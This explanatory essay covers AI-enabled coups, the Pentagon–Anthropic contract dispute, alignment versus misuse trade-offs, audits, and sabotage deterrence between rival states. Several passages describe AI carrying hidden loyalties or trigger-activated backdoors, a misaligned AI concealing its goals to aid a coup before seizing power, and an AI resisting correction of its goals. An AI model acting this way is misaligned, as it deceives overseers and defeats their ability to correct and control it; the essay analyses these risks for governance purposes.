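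This coup requires armed forces that depend heavily on autonomous weapons, which might take much longer to build than the AI that designs them. Forethought replies that a plotter would not need the whole army, because past coups have succeeded with a few battalions when other forces did not intervene. But a small robot force would still need fuel, ammunition and repairs, and people would probably supply some of these for years. Reeves would be much more vulnerable until AI took over those jobs too.

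A plotter with far better hacking tools than everyone else could take over another organisation's military robots without planting anything in them in advance, or could secretly build new ones. A head of state could also take power more slowly, without robots, by using AI to plan a political campaign, produce propaganda and find weaknesses in the constitution. Politicians already try to do these things with human advisers, so this route probably needs the fewest new inventions.

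### How a foreign rival helps a plotter

International competition gives a leader respectable reasons for most of the steps Reeves took. He can justify keeping the work secret because foreign spies might steal it, and replacing human researchers because any of them might be a spy. He can justify merging competing laboratories because the country needs to pool its chips. If war seems close, he can also argue that there is no time to finish testing military AI, and that it should obey the commander-in-chief without hesitation.

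A race would help to disguise a leader who was planning to seize power, because honest leaders might make the same requests. Suppose one leader in a hundred is planning to seize power, and every such leader would ask for exclusive access to the best AI. In calm times, perhaps 5% of honest leaders would ask for it too. A colleague who heard the request should then think there was about a 17% chance of a plot, which is enough to justify an investigation. If a race led 80% of honest leaders to ask, the chance would be only about 1%.

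A race would also make seizing power more rewarding. If one country's AI let it dominate all the others, whoever seized that country could rule far beyond its borders. Katzke and Futerman's argument about the danger to democracy in the winning state therefore matters to foreigners too, who might distrust that state's government but still prefer it to an engineer who had overthrown it.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

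There is no public record of an attempted AI-enabled coup. But in 2026 the US Defense Department and Anthropic fought over who decides what a military AI may do.

Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Seeks Court Rehearing In Fight Against Pentagon Blacklisting*. The company ruled out using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. Dario Amodei accepted that the military, not private firms, should make operational decisions, but argued that current AI was too unreliable for such weapons. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), a blog post summarising a court's opinion, reports that in January Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered "any lawful use" wording for the department's AI contracts.

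When Anthropic refused to drop its limits, Hegseth labelled the company a supply-chain risk under two laws, and the two labels went to different courts. In August Rita Lin, a federal judge in San Francisco, struck one of them down as "illegal and baseless" (MeriTalk's *Federal Judge Rules DOD Anthropic Supply Risk Designation Is Illegal*). Lin found that the government had punished Anthropic for criticising it, and that the company had no backdoor access to models in national security systems. She also said the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier.

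Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that an appeals court in Washington upheld the other label in September by two votes to one. The majority thought the Pentagon had reasonably feared that Anthropic might alter Claude's design to stop it from doing work the department considered authorised. Associated Press' *Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the judges did not doubt the company's good intentions, but held that the law concerned what Anthropic did, not why. Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case. On 20 November, Morse (2026) wrote in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the court probably would.

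A more powerful AI would give companies and governments more reason to worry about each other. A company that can train a model to refuse mass surveillance can also train it to refuse a democratic government's legitimate orders. Its chief executive could also secretly add a rule of his own. But if AI suppliers may set no limits beyond the law, the officials who decide what counts as lawful gain a great deal of power, and the AI will not refuse their orders, whereas a soldier might.

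The dispute also shows how hard it can be for a state to stop using an AI whose makers it distrusts. In late March, weeks after Hegseth acted against Anthropic, The Week's *Judge sides with Anthropic in Pentagon AI fight* cited a report that Claude was "deeply embedded" in military systems and that the Pentagon was still using it in its bombing campaign in Iran.

### Does better alignment make hijacking more likely?

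A hijacker needs an AI that reliably carries out long plans. Research that helps developers make AI obedient might therefore make it less likely to escape human control but more likely to be misused. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung take both dangers seriously, but argue that reducing one need not always increase the other.

If an AI shares the goals of only one group, that group can use it against everyone else. One solution, close to Yudkowsky's, is for the AI to give weight to the interests of everyone who could be harmed, so that it ignores no one. An AI might also be aligned well enough not to seize power itself, but not well enough to carry out a dictator's plans. Or a partly aligned AI might help with one terrible act and still escape control later.

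Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung also distinguish an AI that keeps the goals people gave it from one that adopts their new goals when they change their minds. Suppose engineers train an AI to protect the constitution, and the president later decides to ignore it. The first kind of AI would refuse to help him, while the second would help. But the first kind would also resist a government that had good reasons to correct the AI's goals, which is one way people could lose control of it.

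Techniques that make AI safer can also help people misuse it. A hijacker can train a model to obey one person with much the same method that developers use to train it to refuse harmful requests. "Constitutional AI: Harmlessness from AI Feedback", which introduced a method in which one model grades another's answers against written principles, acknowledges that the method could make it easier to train "pernicious systems". Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung conclude that many current techniques, and foreseeable improvements to them, plausibly increase the risk of catastrophic misuse.

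This does not mean that alignment research is a mistake. Suppose a disobedient AI causes a catastrophe half the time, and alignment research raises the chance that the AI obeys from 60% to 90%. The total risk then depends on how often the people in charge would abuse an obedient AI:

| Chance that leaders abuse an obedient AI | Total risk if it obeys with 60% probability | Total risk if it obeys with 90% probability |
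|---|---|---|
| 10% | 26% | 14% |
| 60% | 56% | 59% |

In the first row, better alignment raises the risk from abuse from 6% to 9%, but the risk from disobedience falls from 20% to 5%. Better alignment increases the total risk only when an obedient AI in these leaders' hands is more dangerous than a disobedient one. A citizen of a well-governed democracy and a prisoner in a dictatorship could therefore reasonably disagree about whether they want their governments to solve alignment.

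A plotter might also go ahead with an AI that only seemed obedient. Forethought notes that a misaligned AI could hide its own goals, help someone stage a coup, and later take power itself. Weak alignment would stop a plotter only if he noticed that the AI was unreliable, and a secretive leader with few people to check his work would be less likely to notice.

### Laws, audits and divided control

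A developer could train AI to obey the law even when a leader tells it not to, and to refuse to insert secret loyalties or bypass security. This would help most against officials who try to capture a project openly. It would fail against a dictator who makes the law himself, or an insider who trains the AI to follow the rules only until he gives a signal.

The AI would also need to determine what the law requires. In a constitutional crisis, the president, the courts and the legislature may all claim to be acting legally. An AI that refused every disputed order would be useless in an emergency, but one that accepted any plausible legal argument would be easy to exploit, especially if its owner had another AI to write the arguments. Armed forces now leave these judgements to the people who operate their AI, and may be reluctant to let it overrule a general.

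Audits could help find hidden loyalties that the rules failed to prevent. Forethought recommends that auditors examine the model, its training data and the code that trained it. They would have to start with the systems a project uses for its own research, since one disloyal research model could corrupt everything it later built. The greatest difficulty is finding an auditor that is both independent and capable. The project's own AI may share the hidden loyalty, while an outside auditor with a weaker AI may not be good enough to find it.

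A state could also prevent anyone from changing the directive alone. Suppose a new training run needs the approval of three officials out of five, and each has an independent 10% chance of joining a plot. The chance that at least three would join is less than 1%. But if the president appoints all five, or can dismiss any who refuse, their choices are hardly independent. It would be safer to draw them from the legislature, the courts and different parties. The state could divide command of its military AI in the same way, so that no one person commands enough of it to stage a coup.

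Some of these people might need only the power to stop the project. Yudkowsky considered appointing a "Last Judge", who would look at the future a superintelligence expected to create and could only approve or veto it. The judge could block the builders but could not substitute his own goals. A corrupt judge could still threaten a veto to win concessions, so even this limited role would attract people who wanted power.

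An army that bought its AI from several suppliers would be less exposed to a secret loyalty in any one supplier's AI. If three companies each supplied a third of its robots, a disloyal chief executive at one of them could turn only that third against the government. This works only if the companies develop their AI separately. If all three had built on the same model, tampering with it could affect every robot.

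Having several suppliers would not help much against a government that wanted to abuse AI. If one company refused to allow mass surveillance, officials could buy from another. Suppliers could resist better if they all kept the same limits, but that would let a few private companies decide together what an elected government may do. A limit set in law by the legislature would be more legitimate, and officials couldn't avoid it by changing supplier.

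A determined leader might remove many of these protections on the way to seizing power. Forethought accepts this, but thinks the protections would still help, because one person cannot easily remove all of them and some leaders would consider a coup only if they saw a clear opportunity. It also argues that powerful people should support them while they don't know who would benefit from a coup. This argument weakens once one of those people expects to lead the winning project, so governments have a better chance of agreeing on the rules early.

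### Would a single national project be worse?

American proposals for a Manhattan Project for AI would put the work under one authority, which has some advantages. A government could guard one site better than several companies' offices, which would make foreign tampering harder. Officials could supervise the work directly and prevent a chief executive from acting alone. Merging the companies would also end the race between them, and in Armstrong and colleagues' model, fewer competitors usually means less corner-cutting.

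But a single project would also put everything a plotter needs in one place. It would have most of the country's chips and the only copy of its best AI, and it could stay ahead of everyone outside for years. The researchers best able to check its work would all be its employees. The armed forces would have nowhere else to buy comparable systems, and a hidden loyalty in one model could spread to all the systems they bought. A foreign agent who got in could also do more damage, because so much would be concentrated in one project.

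Separate companies could check one another, but each would have a leader who might attempt a coup. Suppose each leader has a 5% chance of trying, and an attempt would succeed 60% of the time if there were only one project. The total risk with a single project would then be 3%. With three companies, the chance that at least one leader tries is about 14%. If the other two companies could usually stop an attempt, so that only 10% succeeded, the total risk would fall to about 1.4%. If 30% succeeded, the risk would be about 4.3%, higher than with a single project.

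Competition between AI companies protects the state only if they are close enough in capability to expose or resist one another. A company that automated its research first and pulled far ahead would be almost as dangerous as a national project, and might face less public supervision. Forethought recommends that governments avoid centralising AI development unless it is necessary to reduce other risks, and that they make any central project resistant to coups from the start.

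A government worried about a foreign rival may centralise AI development anyway. It could still keep some of the benefits of competition by funding a separate team, with its own chips and a comparable model, whose only job is to examine the main project's work. That team would have to report to someone other than the project's director, and the president alone should not be able to close it. It would use chips and skilled staff that could otherwise speed up the project, so it would be an obvious target for cuts if the rival seemed to be catching up.

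## Could rivals stop the project by sabotage or force?

A major power could probably delay another's self-improving AI project by months through hacking, sabotage or bombing. Stopping the work for good would be much harder, because engineers can copy software and replace chips. Since 2025, strategists have argued over whether the threat of such attacks could deter a state from trying to build superintelligence.

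### Why a rival might attack first

A preventive attack is one a state makes because it expects to be weaker later. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, argue that a state watching a rival automate AI research would have two reasons to consider one. The rival might build a superintelligence it controls, or one that nobody controls. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, doubt that American promises of peaceful use would reassure Russia. They add that even a country's allies would have reason for alarm, since an escaped AI would threaten them too.

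The prospect of a preventive war is still fairly remote, according to Burdette and Demelash (2025), in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They judge its probability low in absolute terms. A RAND version of their work, which Clark (2025), in *Import AI 430*, quotes at length, says the danger depends on four things:

- how the balance of power is likely to shift
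- how well an attack would work
- what it would cost
- whether leaders think conflict with the rival is coming anyway

War is most likely if leaders expect AGI to bring explosive growth, decisive military advantages and a durable lead for whoever gets it first. If AI spreads slowly through economies and armies, a state that is behind can expect to catch up and has less reason to fight. Clark notes that this puts people who brief governments in an awkward position, because convincing leaders that AI is immensely powerful could make war more likely.

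Burdette and Demelash also find preventive war more likely to be fought to keep a monopoly on AGI than to stop a rival from gaining one, so the attacker might be the frontrunner. One plausible reason is that a state with AGI knows what it stands to lose and may have better weapons, whereas a state that is behind would have to start a war based on a forecast.

### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

Hendrycks and colleagues want to turn the temptation to attack rival projects into a system of deterrence, which they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). Each state would warn its rivals that it will sabotage any project that threatens to dominate the rest, and would accept that they could do the same to its own projects. Alexandr Wang co-authored the proposal in March 2025, two months after he ran an advertisement telling Trump that America must win the AI war.

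The threats form a ladder:

1. Spying on a project to learn how close it is to success.
2. Covert sabotage of its work.
3. Open cyberattacks.
4. Physical strikes on data centres.
5. Wider hostilities, including attacks on targets that have nothing to do with AI.

A state would start with milder actions and escalate only if its rival continued the project. This would give the rival several chances to back down and show it roughly what the state would not tolerate.

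The name imitates mutual assured destruction, or MAD, but under MAD a state retaliates after a nuclear attack, while under MAIM it acts before the rival's project succeeds. Hendrycks and Khoja compare this with American efforts to disrupt Iran's nuclear programme. They argue that the threat therefore works even if nobody can tell who carried out the sabotage, since a state that expects to lose its project has a reason to hold back. They hope MAIM would prevent a dash for superintelligence for some years, until states had a more verifiable arrangement.

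Eliezer Yudkowsky had proposed something similar in TIME in 2023. According to *Refining MAIM* (2025), a paper by David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, he wanted a treaty against frontier AI whose members would be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike. Under that treaty, states would use force to uphold a rule they had agreed on. The simplest forms of MAIM need no treaty, which makes them easier to start but leaves each state to decide for itself when to attack.

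The threat can deter a rival only if the rival knows which actions would trigger an attack. The state making the threat must be able to detect those actions in time and halt the project, and the rival must believe that state would attack. The rival must also expect to be better off stopping than continuing.

### Where is the line?

Hendrycks and colleagues would draw the line at fully automated AI research. In a post that MIRI quotes, Hendrycks describes thousands of AIs doing all the research. He thinks this would probably take months and that outsiders could detect and disrupt it.

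Automation arrives gradually, however, so a state can advance in steps that are each too small to justify an attack. According to Anthropic's index, Claude led 26% of the company's research in August 2026, but always with a human in the loop, so Anthropic had not crossed Hendrycks's line. A Chinese official who saw that figure might still wonder whether to act at 60%, 90% or 100%. Waiting for full automation would leave little time to respond, and any lower threshold would be arbitrary.

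Hendrycks and Khoja reply that an ambiguous red line can also deter. American generals have indicated that they might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack with nuclear weapons, without saying how destructive it would have to be, and no rival has brought down the American power grid with a cyberattack. Delaney gives another example in *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*, a review of the debate. Nobody has specified what a Russian jet must do before a NATO country shoots it down, but Russia would probably be bolder if it knew there would be no response.

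These examples involve hostile acts that a state can easily avoid, but AI companies automate their research every day to save money. To stay well clear of a vague line, they would have to keep giving up some of those savings. A clearer line might have to come much earlier in AI development. MIRI suggests restricting advanced chip production or large concentrations of compute, which outsiders could monitor more easily, though this would also delay some of AI's benefits.

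### Could a rival see it in time?

A satellite can photograph a data centre but not the research inside it. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that states would find it harder to observe one another's progress than MAIM's proponents acknowledge. Even developers cannot reliably predict how good their next model will be at finding software flaws, and they can make a finished model more capable by giving it better tools. Anthropic took months to discover that its models had broken into three organisations, and foreign spies would usually know less about a developer's models than the developer does.

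Hendrycks and Khoja respond that security at most laboratories is lax enough for a well-resourced state to learn a great deal. The original proposal also says that states could use the threat of sabotage to demand inspections. MIRI finds this circular, because a state would need the inspections to know when to carry out its threat. The state could instead threaten something unrelated to AI, but its rival would have good reason to resist such blackmail.

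How long rivals have to act depends on how fast automated research turns into superintelligence. Abecassis worries that it could take days or weeks, while Hendrycks and Khoja say most projections give months to years. If spies needed two months to notice an intelligence explosion and leaders needed another month to decide what to do, a six-month explosion would leave three months to act, but a six-week one would end before the spies noticed it.

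A state with poor intelligence could also attack too early. Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of RAND raised this danger in their 2025 critique of MAIM. Hendrycks and Khoja agree that the danger exists, but say the race would create it even without their proposal. That is partly right, but a government that has publicly promised to act may find it harder to wait for better evidence.

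### What Osirak and Stuxnet delayed

In June 1981, Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a French-built nuclear reactor near Baghdad, before it had begun operating. Iraq never rebuilt the reactor, but the strike pushed Saddam Hussein to expand a secret effort to enrich uranium for a bomb. This effort was harder to detect than a reactor, and it lasted until the 1991 Gulf War and the inspections that followed. Historians still disagree about whether the strike delayed an Iraqi bomb or brought one closer.

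Stuxnet, a computer worm discovered in 2010, damaged centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, at Iran's Natanz site. Most experts attribute it to the United States and Israel. MIRI notes that it probably affected only 11% of the centrifuges it could have, and Iran installed replacements and carried on. If an attack removed 11% of an AI project's chips, research limited by compute would take about 12% longer, which would add about six weeks to a year's work.

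AI is in one respect harder to destroy than a reactor or a hall of centrifuges, because its most valuable part, the model's weights, is easy to copy. The weights of even a very large model fit on a single portable drive. If ten data centres each held a copy, an attacker with an independent 80% chance of destroying each one would destroy all ten only about 11% of the time. On average two would survive, and one would be enough to preserve the AI.

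The project would still have lost four-fifths of its compute, and could run far fewer experiments. Hendrycks and Khoja stress this weakness. The largest data centres cost billions of dollars and are hard to put underground because they give off so much heat. Protecting them would take time and money that a state in a race would rather spend on research.

Whether a delay is enough depends on what the attacker does with it. In the earlier example, where State A has a six-month lead, sabotage that stopped A for six months could let State B catch up. But if B used those months to race ahead, A would then have the same reason to sabotage B. Abecassis has seen a similar pattern in tabletop exercises with people playing the US and Chinese governments. The players often sabotaged each other's projects, and development slowed, but he has not yet seen anyone halt it. Such games depend heavily on their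 designers' assumptions, so they are weak evidence about real attacks.

A saboteur might not need to destroy anything. Delaney suggests that China could plant hidden flaws in an American model, or just claim to have done so, and the United States might then be afraid to use the model in its armed forces. Stealing a rival's model weights could also reduce the danger to the thief. A defender of MAIM, replying to Wildeford and Delaney in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, points out that such theft narrows the gap between the two states, which is also the purpose of sabotage.

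### Would anyone believe the threat?

A state that attacked a nuclear power's data centres would take an enormous risk, and its rival would know this. In 2018, the Trump administration declared that the United States might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. Wildeford and Delaney think China's leaders might rather risk American domination than nuclear war. The United States could encourage that choice by promising massive retaliation for any sabotage. Washington might also fail to recognise a serious threat, since China has issued many "final warnings" that came to nothing.

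Current norms also weaken the threat of sabotage. Governments treat training an AI as ordinary business and firing missiles at a data centre as an outrage. Hendrycks and Khoja expect this to change, as it did with nuclear deterrence, which would have sounded absurd in 1930. They regard the attempt to gain total power as the real aggression and sabotage as self-defence. But the state under attack would have to agree, preferably before a crisis. If Americans saw their AI project as ordinary business, they would probably treat sabotage as the start of a war.

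Delaney puts rough odds on the whole chain of events, taking the United States as the leader and China as the attacker:

| Step | Delaney's estimate |
|---|---|
| China expects to lose nearly all its power if only the United States has superintelligence | 70% |
| If so, China's attacks delay American AI by at least six months | 60% |
| If so, the United States backs down and does not risk a world war | 60% |

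Multiplying these probabilities gives about a 25% chance that MAIM works as predicted. They also imply a 17% chance (0.7 × 0.6 × 0.4) that China does serious damage and the United States refuses to back down. For every three cases in which the threat works, there would be two in which it leads to a confrontation between nuclear powers. These are one researcher's guesses, but anyone who thinks MAIM is fairly likely to work should also calculate the chances of the ways it could fail.

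### A reason to stop

Rehman and his co-authors argue that even a believable threat of attack might not deter a state, because it would lose its AI programme whether it gave in or was attacked. If it ignored the threat, it would at least have a chance of keeping the programme.

This overlooks the money a state saves by stopping early. Suppose superintelligence is worth 10 to a state and costs 2 to build. If sabotage would stop the project nine times out of ten, trying for it is worth 0.1 × 10 − 2 = −1, and the state should give up. If sabotage would work only 70% of the time, trying is worth 0.3 × 10 − 2 = 1, and the state should go ahead. How reliable the sabotage has to be depends on what happens to a state that stops:

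| If the state stops | Sabotage must succeed at least |
|---|---|
| Its rival stops too | 80% of the time |
| Its rival stops too and shares benefits worth 2 | 60% of the time |
| Its rival carries on and gains power over it, a loss of 5 | 87% of the time |

(In the last row, the state also loses 5 if it tries and sabotage stops it.)

Rewarding restraint can therefore make up for unreliable sabotage, while a rival that keeps racing weakens its own threats. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr proposes relying less on threats and more on mutual restraint, assurance and resilience. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that threats are useful even against a state determined to race, because they push it towards less dangerous methods and make it spend resources on protection.

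The United States could promise never to use superintelligence to overthrow China's government, but nobody could enforce the promise once the United States had a decisive advantage. Delaney considers writing the promise into the AI's directive, so that the AI would refuse to help overthrow foreign governments and would block any attempt to build another AI without the same rule. He suspects the United States would not want to accept such a strict limit. China would also need some way to verify that the directive contained the rule.

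### Three possible targets

The United States is the most obvious target, since it has the lead and the largest data centres. China might not attack even if it were frightened, because it could expect to roughly catch up by copying or stealing. Russia has much less hope of keeping up. Hendrycks and Khoja suggest that such a state might prefer war if it could neither disrupt its rivals' projects nor steal their best models. This is a weakness in the "mutual" part of MAIM, because the United States and China can threaten each other's AI projects but cannot deter Russia by threatening an advanced project it does not have.

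American analysts have already discussed attacking China. Jacob Stokes's report for CNAS describes bombing Chinese data centres as the most dangerous way to stop China from reaching AGI first. TechRadar's *Bomb Chinese data centers to prevent development of AGI* quotes his view that cyberattacks "might not provoke large-scale retaliation". Stokes was describing options for an emergency, but Global Times' *Military strikes on China's data centers*, an editorial in a Chinese state newspaper, treated them as a threat. It called talk of such strikes indistinguishable from terrorism and warned that they could become official policy.

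In March 2026 Iran bombed Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain, which according to TechRadar knocked some American military systems offline. China's data centres would be harder to attack than those in two small countries without nuclear weapons. China is a nuclear power, and its planned national computing network could spread the work among cities thousands of kilometres apart. If China's AI learned mainly in factories and robots, an attacker might not know which buildings to target.

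A North Korean project would be easier to damage but perhaps more dangerous to attack. A cluster of tens of thousands of smuggled chips would probably occupy one or two sites with a conspicuous power supply. But North Korea can hit Seoul with artillery as well as nuclear weapons. The United States considered striking the reactor at Yongbyon in 1994, before North Korea had tested a bomb, and chose to negotiate. Kim Jong Un might also mistake an attack on a data centre for the start of an attempt to kill him, especially if the attack cut his communications.

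If the cluster were in China, striking it would mean attacking China, so Washington would do much better to ask Beijing to switch it off. Beijing might well agree, because an AI that North Korea could not control would threaten neighbouring China first.

### Threats that hide or hasten a project

A state that expects sabotage will try to make it harder. It can put its data centres underground, divide the work among many sites, or keep the whole project secret, much as Iraq did after Osirak. But secrecy makes faults and plots harder to notice, and rivals left guessing may assume the worst.

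MAIM's supporters therefore want states to avoid protecting their AI too heavily. The RAND paper that Clark quotes instead recommends dispersed, hardened data centres with spare capacity, so that an attack would achieve less and tempt fewer leaders. Frelinger and Mueller also want to make the AI industry more resilient, however the race goes. Which advice is better depends partly on timing. Completed defences may discourage an attack, but a worried rival has a reason to strike before they are finished.

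Leaving a project exposed would make war less likely, but it would also make theft and hijacking more likely. Delaney suggests that people who prefer MAIM to an American race should want laboratories to forgo the highest level of cybersecurity, so that rivals can see what they are doing and disrupt it by hacking instead of bombing. They should also want data centres far from cities, so that an attack would kill fewer people. But if Chinese spies can get into a laboratory, North Korean hackers have a better chance too, and an insider may find it easier to tamper with the directive.

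Threats could also make a state hurry. If its rival will attack once research is fully automated, the state has a reason to get through that stage before the rival notices. A six-week safety test would give the rival six more weeks to notice. The pressure to hurry would be greatest when AI was beginning to design its own successors and mistakes were hardest to undo. Hendrycks and Khoja expect threats to make states more careful, which is reasonable if a state thinks it cannot finish before it is attacked, but a state that thinks it can will probably speed up.

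### Why Taiwan raises the stakes

Factories in Taiwan make most of the world's advanced chips, including those that Nvidia designs for AI. A Chinese blockade or invasion could cut off the supply to American companies without attacking a data centre in the United States. Hendrycks and Khoja say powerful states could block the supply of the best AI hardware for months or years.

A blockade would take effect slowly. Existing data centres would keep running, so it would do little to stop a project that already had enough chips, though it would do more to prevent the next expansion. China would also lose chips and a great deal of trade. But American export controls already deny it many of the best chips, and it has spent years trying to make its own, so its AI companies might lose less than their American competitors.

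A war over Taiwan could also start for reasons unrelated to AI and then spread to AI projects. Delaney thinks attacks on data centres in the United States would seem much less outlandish once the United States and China were fighting. Each government would know that the other's AI might decide the outcome, and would have fewer reasons to hold back.

The United States is trying to reduce its dependence on Taiwan for AI chips. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of them, is building factories in Arizona. Once those factories can supply enough of what American AI companies need, a blockade of Taiwan will harm those companies less. A Chinese leader who wanted to slow American AI with a blockade would therefore have a reason to act before the factories were finished.

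## What could let rival states slow down?

A state racing a rival it fears could slow down if it were far enough ahead to have time to spare, or if both states agreed to slow down together. A state that relies on its lead does not have to trust its rival, but it needs the rival to stay behind. An agreement can work whoever is ahead, but only if each state can tell whether the other is complying.

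### Spending a lead on safety

In 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner argued that a two-year lead over China would let the United States give up part of that lead to work on alignment in the middle of an intelligence explosion, while a two-month lead would leave no margin for safety. He also expected that once an American victory was clear, China would accept limits on its own AI in return for a share of the benefits.

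Dario Amodei wants democracies to keep a lead for a similar reason. CBS News quotes him as saying it would provide "the breathing room we need in order to pace effectively". His September 2026 essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier", called for outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordination between companies on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. In an earlier interview with ChinaTalk, he agreed that China would jump ahead if America slowed itself down, calling the argument "absolutely correct". His company, Anthropic, argues that democracies already have a substantial lead in compute and mainly need to avoid squandering it.

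Scott Alexander's Astral Codex Ten post *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* estimates that the United States has ten times as much compute as China. If algorithmic efficiency triples each year, China would need about two years of algorithmic progress to train the same model with a tenth of the compute. The post estimates that concrete safety demands would cost the United States perhaps 1–2%. At the same rate of algorithmic progress, losing 2% of its compute would set it back by about a week. A country with a two-year lead could therefore adopt ordinary safety rules and keep nearly all of that lead, but a long pause would give up much more of it.

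The real lead could be much shorter than two years. China could steal the best models or copy the methods behind them, and Rendall and colleagues cite analysts who think espionage would make any advantage short-lived. The leader also can't safely use up its whole lead. A government that believes it is nine months ahead and insists on staying at least six months ahead has three months for safety work. If its spies have overestimated the lead by three months, it has no time for that work.

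A country's lead is also spread across several companies. If the best American laboratory stopped for three months, an American competitor a few weeks behind would overtake it long before a Chinese one did. Washington would have to make all of the American companies stop, so it would face the problem of coordinating rivals at home as well as abroad.

Even a government with plenty of time might be reluctant to use it. It could commit by law to pause when its AI reached a certain level, but it could also repeal that law once the AI got there.

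The rival may not wait either. China's foreign ministry answered Amodei's call with its complaint about "narratives of threat". Beijing already suspects that talk of slowing down is an American bid for dominance, and it sees Amodei as asking China to accept permanent inferiority so that Americans can feel safe.

The usual way to protect the American lead is to restrict China's access to chips. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that US Treasury secretary Scott Bessent sees few Chinese orders for Nvidia's H200 chips, even though China can buy them under licence, because it is building its own supply. He thinks China is probably many years behind, so the restrictions may still give the United States more time. They could also provoke a desperate rival into sabotaging a project it cannot match.

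A lead of several months would help a state run a test of known length or repair a fault that its engineers already understood. It would help much less if alignment turned out to need years of research. In that case, the leader would have to persuade its rivals to stop as well.

### What an agreement would restrict

A moratorium would halt work on superintelligence. A speed limit would let AI advance more slowly, for instance by capping growth in the largest training run at a doubling each year. This limit is looser than it sounds, because if algorithms also became three times as efficient in a year, the best permitted model could improve as much as if its compute had grown sixfold.

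Nobody can directly measure how close a model is to superintelligence, so most proposals limit compute instead. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues) proposes a treaty that would halt dangerous advances but let people keep the safe AI applications they already have. A coalition led by the United States and China would cap the size of training runs and track AI chips. It would also ban research that leads towards superintelligence, since a compute cap would not stop someone from finding a way to get more capability from less compute.

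Few people who want a moratorium want their own country to stop alone. Even Pause AI, which Astral Codex Ten describes as the most extreme of the groups it discusses, mainly asks for an international pause under a treaty that China would also sign. In terms of the earlier models, such a treaty could solve a trust dilemma, but it could not restrain a government that wanted to race regardless of what its rival did.

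### A month's pause or a slowdown until 2040

Two plans published in 2026 would start at very different times. In *Idea: the intelligence explosion convention*, the philosopher William MacAskill (2026) proposes that governments agree in advance on a threshold that marks the start of an intelligence explosion. A panel of experts would use technical benchmarks to decide when AI had crossed it. The United States would then stop frontier AI development for one month and call an international convention, with terms for states that verifiably paused too.

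The delegates would have many problems to settle. MacAskill's list includes preserving democracy once AI can do the work of the army and the police, and controlling dangerous technologies that nobody has invented yet. He also wants rules for claiming resources in space and for treating AIs that might be sentient.

The AI Futures Project, a non-profit research group, wants to slow down much earlier and for much longer. Its plan, *AI 2040: Plan A*, would delay superintelligence until 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). Alexander, who wrote some of the plan, calls a joint regulatory regime with China its "linchpin" in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*. In the plan's scenario, Washington becomes convinced after several alarming new models that it is losing control of AI. Its analysts still insist that China will carry on if America slows down alone, so the two countries regulate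 AI together.

*A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A* compares the treaty to an arms control deal that still lets research on aligning and controlling AI advance. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the plan's authors, also wants AI developers to be radically transparent and AI to spread widely. Life would still change very quickly; *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, the introduction to an interview with him, suggests that the economy could double every year.

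| | MacAskill's convention | Plan A |
|---|---|---|
| Starts | When experts confirm that an intelligence explosion has begun | Before superintelligence, once the US and China agree |
| Length of the slowdown | One month at first | Until 2040 |
| Who must act first | The United States | The United States and China together |
| Main weakness | Very little time to negotiate | Needs agreement early and for many years |

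MacAskill's plan requires much less of the United States. If AI research were running at five times the normal pace, the country would lose five months of ordinary progress by pausing for one month, and it could promise to pause today without asking China. Because the pause would come later, the delegates could also use advanced AI to help them deliberate. But they could not invent, build and install an inspection system in a month, and China would have little reason to join the pause if it doubted that the United States had really stopped.

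Plan A leaves years for that work. But the two governments would have to make large sacrifices before the danger was obvious, and an agreement lasting from the late 2020s to 2040 would have to survive several American presidential elections. RAND found that cooperation is easiest while AGI seems far away, which favours an early deal, but governments tend to act after a disaster, and that is a reason to prefer MacAskill's trigger.

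The plans are compatible in that governments could build the inspection system now and decide later when to slow down. A month's pause would be far more useful if the inspectors were already in place.

### How inspectors could check

Political support for an agreement may depend on whether states can check it, according to IAPS's summary of *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025). The report examines five families of possible agreements and, according to the summary, makes deliberately pessimistic assumptions about the technical and political difficulties. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, where several of the report's authors work, describes an ideal system as one that would show state A that state B was following the rules while keeping both states' most important secrets safe. A Chinese inspector who could read an American model's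 weights would learn that the Americans were obeying an agreed limit, but could also steal the model.

Chips are the easiest part of AI to count. Only a few factories can make the best ones, so inspectors could record each chip's serial number when it left the factory and later check that it was where its owner claimed. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) does something similar with nuclear material, to make sure states do not divert it to weapons. *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) assesses each of the agency's methods as a possible model for AI. The comparison is imperfect, because a chip carries no trace of what it has computed, so inspectors could find every chip in place and still not know how it had been used.

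Satellites can help find large data centres by their power lines and cooling equipment. Inspectors could then visit to count the chips and check the electricity meters. If a site declared 10,000 chips but used only enough power for 4,000 over several months, the other 6,000 might be idle or somewhere else. But meters cannot show whether busy chips are training a banned model or answering customers' questions.

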